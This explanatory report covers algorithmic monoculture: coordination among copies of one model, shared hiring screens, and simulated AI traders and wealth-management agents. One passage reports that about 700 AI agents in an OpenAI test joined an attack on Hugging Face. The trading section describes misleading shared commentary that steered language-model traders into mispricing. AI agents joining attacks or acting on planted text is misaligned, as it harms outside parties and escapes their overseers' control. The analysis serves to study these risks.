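Copies may also converge on an arbitrary choice. This can happen without any contact, as when 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents picked the same name for their work. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this convergence comes from shared weights. Their study gives the clearest comparison of copies with mixed pairs among the experiments discussed here. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. Some only had to give an answer, some earned a reward for matching an unseen partner, and others earned one for differing. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

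| Reward | Two people | Two copies | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| For matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| For differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies agreed more often than different models in every row, even though no information could pass between the partners. Shared weights therefore make agents agree more, although even different models agreed more often than people did. Both kinds of pair also responded to the reward, so the situation mattered too. Telling a model its partner was an identical copy changed the results by only about 2 percentage points, so the copies seem to have matched mainly because they were alike, not because they worked out what a copy would do.

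Agents in contact with each other can come to agree even when their weights give them no reason to favour either option. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested this with ten models, using a single model for all the agents in each group. Each group started evenly split between two meaningless options. A program then picked agents one at a time, showed each one the others' current choices and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree.

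Models often prefer one name to another, such as "yes" to "no", which could have made copies agree without any contact. De Marzo and colleagues therefore used single letters as names and kept swapping them at random. After this correction, almost every model followed the same rule. If m is the share of agents that hold the first option minus the share that hold the second, the chance that an agent picks the first option is

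P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)].

The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0, an agent is equally likely to pick either option. Suppose 60 per cent of agents hold the first option (m = 0.2). An agent with β = 1 picks that option about 60 per cent of the time, so the split stays roughly the same. An agent with β = 3 picks it about 77 per cent of the time, so the majority grows.

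A large group agrees quickly only if β is above about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, a threshold of 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as the group grew. Llama 3 70B could reach agreement in groups of up to about 30 and GPT-4o in groups of up to about 80. GPT-4 Turbo's limit was around 1,000, though De Marzo and colleagues timed agreement at that size in only one simulation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they studied.

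Shared weights are probably not essential for this kind of agreement, because models from three developers all tended to follow the majority. But De Marzo and colleagues did not test a group that mixed different models. When *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026, De Marzo told the news site ScienceAlert that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can already cooperate on complex tasks (Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*).

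A slightly harder task can prevent agreement. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), agents exchanged messages to settle on a number and had no preference about which one. They often failed even when no agent tried to disrupt the process, and larger groups failed more often. Most groups that failed stalled or ran out of time.

### What the share of agents on one model can show

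In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents in a test, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on one model and about 5 per cent on another.

The 95 per cent figure is weak evidence that shared weights made the agents act together unless we also know how many agents ran on each model. Suppose a test has 19,000 agents on model A and 1,000 on model B. If 665 of the A agents and 35 of the B agents join an attack, 95 per cent of the attackers run on A, but agents on both models joined at the same rate of 3.5 per cent. If the test instead had 10,000 agents on each model, the same 665 and 35 attackers would mean that agents on A were 19 times as likely to join.

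Even a large difference in rates would not show that sharing weights was the cause. Model A might be more willing to break rules, in which case a single A agent among other models would be just as likely to join. The A agents might also have had harder tasks or more time. To measure the effect of sharing weights, researchers would have to give A agents the same tasks and opportunities to communicate in groups of copies and in mixed groups, then compare how often they joined.

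## What happens when many organisations use the same model?

Two employers can rent the same hiring model without being in contact. Each picks the model that suits it best, and neither has much reason to consider what happens to applicants or to the other firm if everyone makes the same choice.

### How a better ranking can leave every firm worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can leave the firms themselves worse off. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can have its own staff rank the applicants or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant on its list who is still available.

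Suppose two firms each rank the same three applicants, one excellent and two equally poor. Each firm's staff put the excellent applicant first 50 per cent of the time, second 30 per cent and third 20 per cent, and the two firms' staff make independent mistakes. The vendor's ranking puts the excellent applicant first 55 per cent of the time, second 25 per cent and third 20 per cent.

If both firms rely on their staff, the firm that hires first gets the excellent applicant half the time. When it hires a poor one instead, the other firm chooses between the two who remain. Its staff prefer the excellent applicant 65 per cent of the time: the 50 per cent of lists that have this applicant first, plus half of the 30 per cent that have them second. The chance that one of the firms hires the excellent applicant is therefore

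0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.825.

If both firms use the vendor's ranking, they hire the top two names on one list, so the chance is only

0.55 + 0.25 = 0.80.

The table shows your firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant, before anyone knows which firm will hire first.

| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Your firm uses its staff | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Your firm uses the vendor | 44.4% | 40.0% |

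Using the vendor is better for your firm whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each has a 40.0 per cent chance, compared with 41.3 per cent when neither does, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. The loss comes from the second hire. When the vendor's list has a poor applicant at the top, the second firm still has to use the same faulty list, whereas its own staff would have given it a fresh opinion.

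Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list is better on average than the second name on that list. This makes a separate opinion useful to the firm that hires second. The other is that this firm does better when the firm before it chose less accurately, because more good applicants are left. Under these conditions, however accurate the staff are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that both firms will choose even though both would do better if neither used it.

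The paradox occurs only when the vendor's ranking is better than the staff's, but not by too much. If it is far better, both firms gain from using it. The paradox also depends on the type of error in the rankings. In a standard model called Plackett–Luce, each place on the list goes to one of the remaining applicants, with chances that depend only on their quality. The second name on a shared list is then as good as the top name on a new ranking of the remaining applicants, so sharing does no harm. For one other type of error and a pool of 15 applicants, a firm does slightly better by sharing its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

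The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's realistic examples are small. In one with three applicants, the firms' hires are worth about 4 per cent less than if both had used their staff. In another with three firms, each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

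### The same person rejected everywhere

Kleinberg and Raghavan measure the quality of the people hired, but a shared model may matter more to those who are turned away. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term "outcome homogenisation" for the tendency of the same people to get a bad result from every organisation they deal with. Their measure compares the share of people who fail everywhere with the share expected if decisions were independent. If k employers reject shares f₁, f₂ and so on of the applicants, it is

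H = (share rejected by all k employers) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k).

Suppose three employers each reject half of all applicants. If their decisions were independent, 12.5 per cent of applicants would be rejected by all three. If the actual figure is 25 per cent, H, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate, is 2. If all three use the same model and the same cut-off, they reject the same half, and H is 4.

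Bommasani and colleagues then tested what raises H. They trained small models for separate tasks, such as predicting from US census records whether someone has a job or health insurance. In some sets, all the models were trained on the same people's records, while in others each model was trained on different people's records from the same source. Models trained on the same records usually failed the same people more often. Error rates were almost identical in both kinds of sets, so testing each model's accuracy would have missed the difference.

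Sharing a model had less consistent effects. For tasks on photographs of celebrities, classifiers built on one large image model failed on the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch. For text, the results depended on how a shared language model was adapted. Training only a final classifier and leaving the model's weights unchanged gave the most homogeneous results. But a method that kept 99.92 per cent of the weights fixed gave results about as varied as one that could change all of them. The tasks were simple and the models much smaller than today's, but the results suggest that the proportion of shared weights is a poor guide to how often every system will fail the same person.

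### Three million job applicants

The best field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The data cover about 3.4 million people and 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. A model then either recommended the applicant for the position or did not. Someone who applied again within 330 days was judged on the same games.

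Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation, as did 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. An applicant without a recommendation is very likely to be rejected before any person considers the application. If each position had independently turned down 41.8 per cent of applicants, the average rate, these figures would have been about 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent. The researchers used a more careful baseline, based on each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed figure was still higher for every number of applications.

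Pymetrics had 555 models for the 1,746 positions, so positions often shared a model. But only 42 models served more than one company. Anyone who applied to two companies that used the same model got the same score from both, but very few people did. The study's comparisons between companies therefore mainly measure the effect of sharing a vendor, its games and its methods.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections closely matched what would be expected if the companies had decided independently, which the researchers take as a sign that the excess at pymetrics may come from centralised screening. But the invented applications were written to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, just as questions differ in difficulty, so unrelated employers would also tend to reject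 the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of how good the applicants were. The study therefore shows that the same people were rejected more often than chance predicts, but not how much of this was due to the shared vendor.

The records did allow a test of whether people could avoid rejection by applying elsewhere. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52. The researchers then limited each person to positions linked, through other people's applications, to those they had chosen. With this limit, an applicant needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

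### Who gains when firms share a model

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the worry about exclusion is overstated. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs and every job is filled, ten people end up without one whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. A firm that loses its first choice moves down the list, so the next firm hires the person whom the shared algorithm ranks second. But if the firms use different algorithms, someone can be left out even if every algorithm ranks them second, because each firm may have a different favourite.

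This argument holds where the number of places is fixed. If each organisation accepts everyone above a set score, organisations using different algorithms accept more people in total than organisations sharing one. Loans may be closer to this case than jobs are, since a bank can lend to anyone it considers safe. Hedden and Raghavan also grant that a shared algorithm is more likely to shut out a whole group if algorithms tend to rank all the members of some group last. But they add that bias is easier to find in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

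Kim and colleagues, whose study of models' wrong answers was described earlier, simulated both situations with 20 language models, 60 real résumés and 30 job descriptions. In the first simulation, all the firms had the same job to fill, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. If every firm used the same model, 75 per cent would get none, because all the firms would interview the same people.

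In the second simulation, each firm could hire only one person, so the number of people with jobs stayed the same. Applicants who found work did best when all firms used one model, because the top-ranked applicants had offers from every firm and could take the one they liked most. A single model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. A shared model can therefore help people who don't have time to send many applications.

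Among the language-model arrangements, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model, which fits Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory. They did best when each used one of the newest models. Those models agreed with one another more than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Accuracy here means agreement with the researchers' hand-scored ratings of 30 of the résumés. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

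### Simulated traders

In financial markets, many organisations' decisions affect the same prices. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed the danger in a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026). FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes her as saying that agents which respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". In April, Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the Bank was using simulations to study AI risks and would focus on such herding.

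Breeden's remark is a warning about what could happen. The two studies below are simulations, so their results also describe what could happen, given their assumptions, rather than what has been measured in real markets.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (September 2026) first gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. It then removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value. The remainders were correlated across models, which limits how far averaging can cancel them out, as the earlier formula implies. Their variance was 0.021 for one model and could not fall below 0.010 however many such models were averaged.

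The researchers then simulated a market for one share, whose true value began at $100, jumped to $120 and later fell to $90. Each simulation mixed traders running on one language model with traders that bought and sold at random. The more language-model traders there were, the more closely the price followed the true value, because the judgement they shared was correct in this case.

It became harmful when every trader read the same eight pieces of commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and advised trading on a lower one. If a share is worth $120 but trades at $100, a trader who believes the $120 is 25 per cent too high values the share at $96 and sells instead of buying. In markets made up entirely of language-model traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Depending on the model, only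 42 to 68 per cent of the language-model traders' orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100 per cent when the commentary was neutral.

No simulation combined different language models, so the study doesn't show how much a mixture would help. But the same commentary misled two Claude models and a Google model, so a market made up of those three would probably have gone wrong too. The shared text caused most of the harm, and it could do so without shared weights.

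### A model of automated wealth management

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, October 2026) separates the effect of sharing a model from the effect of sharing automatic trading rules. It simulates AI agents that invest clients' money in 20 large US companies, using real share returns from 1990 to 2022. The agents follow fixed equations and are not language models. Each agent's views about which shares will do well come partly from its AI provider, partly from a consensus among all providers and partly from the client's own situation. Some agents also have safety rules. Half cut their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30 per cent sell half their holdings after a 15 per cent loss.

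However many clients there are, their agents' views amount to only a few independent opinions. The effective number approaches

1 / [(1 − h)(c + (1 − c)H)],

where h is the share of the variation in views that is personal to the client and c is the share of the rest that all providers have in common. H here measures market concentration, as the sum of the squares of the providers' market shares. With h = 0.4, c = 0.48 and H = 0.66, which reflects one provider's 80.5 per cent share of chatbot use, the result is 2.0. Splitting the market among countless tiny providers would raise it only to 3.5.

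This concentration did not make falls in the whole market worse. When agents managed 5 per cent of the market, their trading pushed the index down by at least 1.41 per cent in the worst one per cent of five-day periods, and having one provider instead of many did not increase that figure. Views mostly move money from one share to another, so they cause little market-wide selling. The safety rules cause market-wide selling because they make many agents reduce their holdings of every share at once.

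Kohli concludes that concentration on a few models drives crowding, in which many clients buy or sell the same shares together. The simulations support this only weakly. Replacing the actual mix of providers with ten equal ones reduced the measure of crowding by 1 per cent when agents' views were of ordinary strength and by 5 per cent when they were strong, each with a margin of 3 points. Making advice more personal had a larger effect, reducing crowding by 10 and 15 per cent respectively.

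Spreading agents across several providers limited the damage when false information reached one provider, but not when it reached all of them. Kohli made some agents too pessimistic for five days, as a poisoned news source might. When the error affected a provider used by 80 per cent of agents, the index fell by up to 1.05 per cent. When it affected one of ten equal providers, the index fell by 0.19 per cent. When the same false report reached every provider, the index fell by about 1.2 to 1.3 per cent in both markets.

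Kohli also replayed past crises with agents holding 10 per cent of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of almost 40 per cent without them, by about 8.6 percentage points. They did not deepen the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, because they sold early and began buying again before the market reached its lowest point. The model leaves out professional traders who might buy when the agents sell, or sell ahead of them, so the real effect could be smaller or larger.

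### What the remedies cost

Kohli tested several remedies on identical simulated markets. The table's middle column shows how much each remedy changed the fall that agents cause in the worst one per cent of five-day periods. The last column shows the change in clients' risk-adjusted yearly return. Figures in brackets are margins of error.

| Remedy | Worst falls | Clients' return (percentage points) |
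|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) | +0.03 (±0.22) |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% (±4) | −2.26 (±0.26) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 (±0.13) |
| Different safety-rule settings for each agent | −52% (±6) | −0.02 (±0.28) |
| Cap on agents' trading in stress | −35% (±4) | 0.00 (±0.21) |
| Last three together | −63% (±4) | +0.36 (±0.34) |

Staggering the agents' actions worked far better than changing their models. Varying the settings helped most with rules that respond to volatility, and spreading out trades helped most with rules that respond to losses. The combined remedy reduced the worst falls by 59 to 70 per cent under 14 other sets of assumptions, but had no clear effect on clients' returns in those runs. Average returns can also hide unequal losses, because clients whose agents sell last in a worsening crash lose more than those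 whose agents sell first.

Random noise failed in this market because it made agents trade constantly, but it may suit hiring better. Hedden and Raghavan report that the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who worked on both studies of outcome homogenisation, favours individual firms randomising some of their decisions. Suppose ten employers use the same screening model, and each reads a random 5 per cent of the applications it rejects. Someone the model always rejects has a 40 per cent chance that at least one employer will read their application. A typical position at pymetrics had about 2,400 applications and turned down about 1,000, so the employer would have to read about 50 more applications. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that having an application read is worth much to someone who still doesn't get the job. If it does lead to a job, another applicant loses that place.

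Using different models makes firms less accurate if some of the models are worse, as Kim and colleagues' simulation showed. Hedden and Raghavan suggest instead combining many algorithms into one that all firms use. This could match or beat a market where each firm has its own algorithm, because every decision would draw on all the algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical, and competing firms would have to agree to pool their algorithms. All firms would also rank people identically, so the same people would still be at the bottom of every list.

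Monitoring is easier than changing how decisions are made, but a regulator has to measure the right thing. Across 240 simulated economies, Kohli used data from the first half of each run to predict the worst falls in the second half. An index built from agents' total trading, public share prices and an estimate of how much trades move prices explained 56 per cent of the variation in those falls, while the providers' market shares explained none.

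Companies could supply the trading totals without revealing any client's trades by adding random noise to the totals. With ten million clients, a trading cap based on the noisy totals worked as well as one based on exact figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on an extra 23 per cent of days.

In hiring, a regulator would have to follow the same person across employers. The workforce reports that US companies file do not allow this, but vendors such as pymetrics have records that do. Pooling these records across positions can hide racial disparities. Across all positions, pymetrics' recommendations met the usual US standard, under which no racial group's selection rate should fall below four-fifths of the highest group's. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6 per cent of positions fell short for Black applicants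 by a statistically significant margin. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access to their data, partly because findings like these may discourage companies from sharing it voluntarily.
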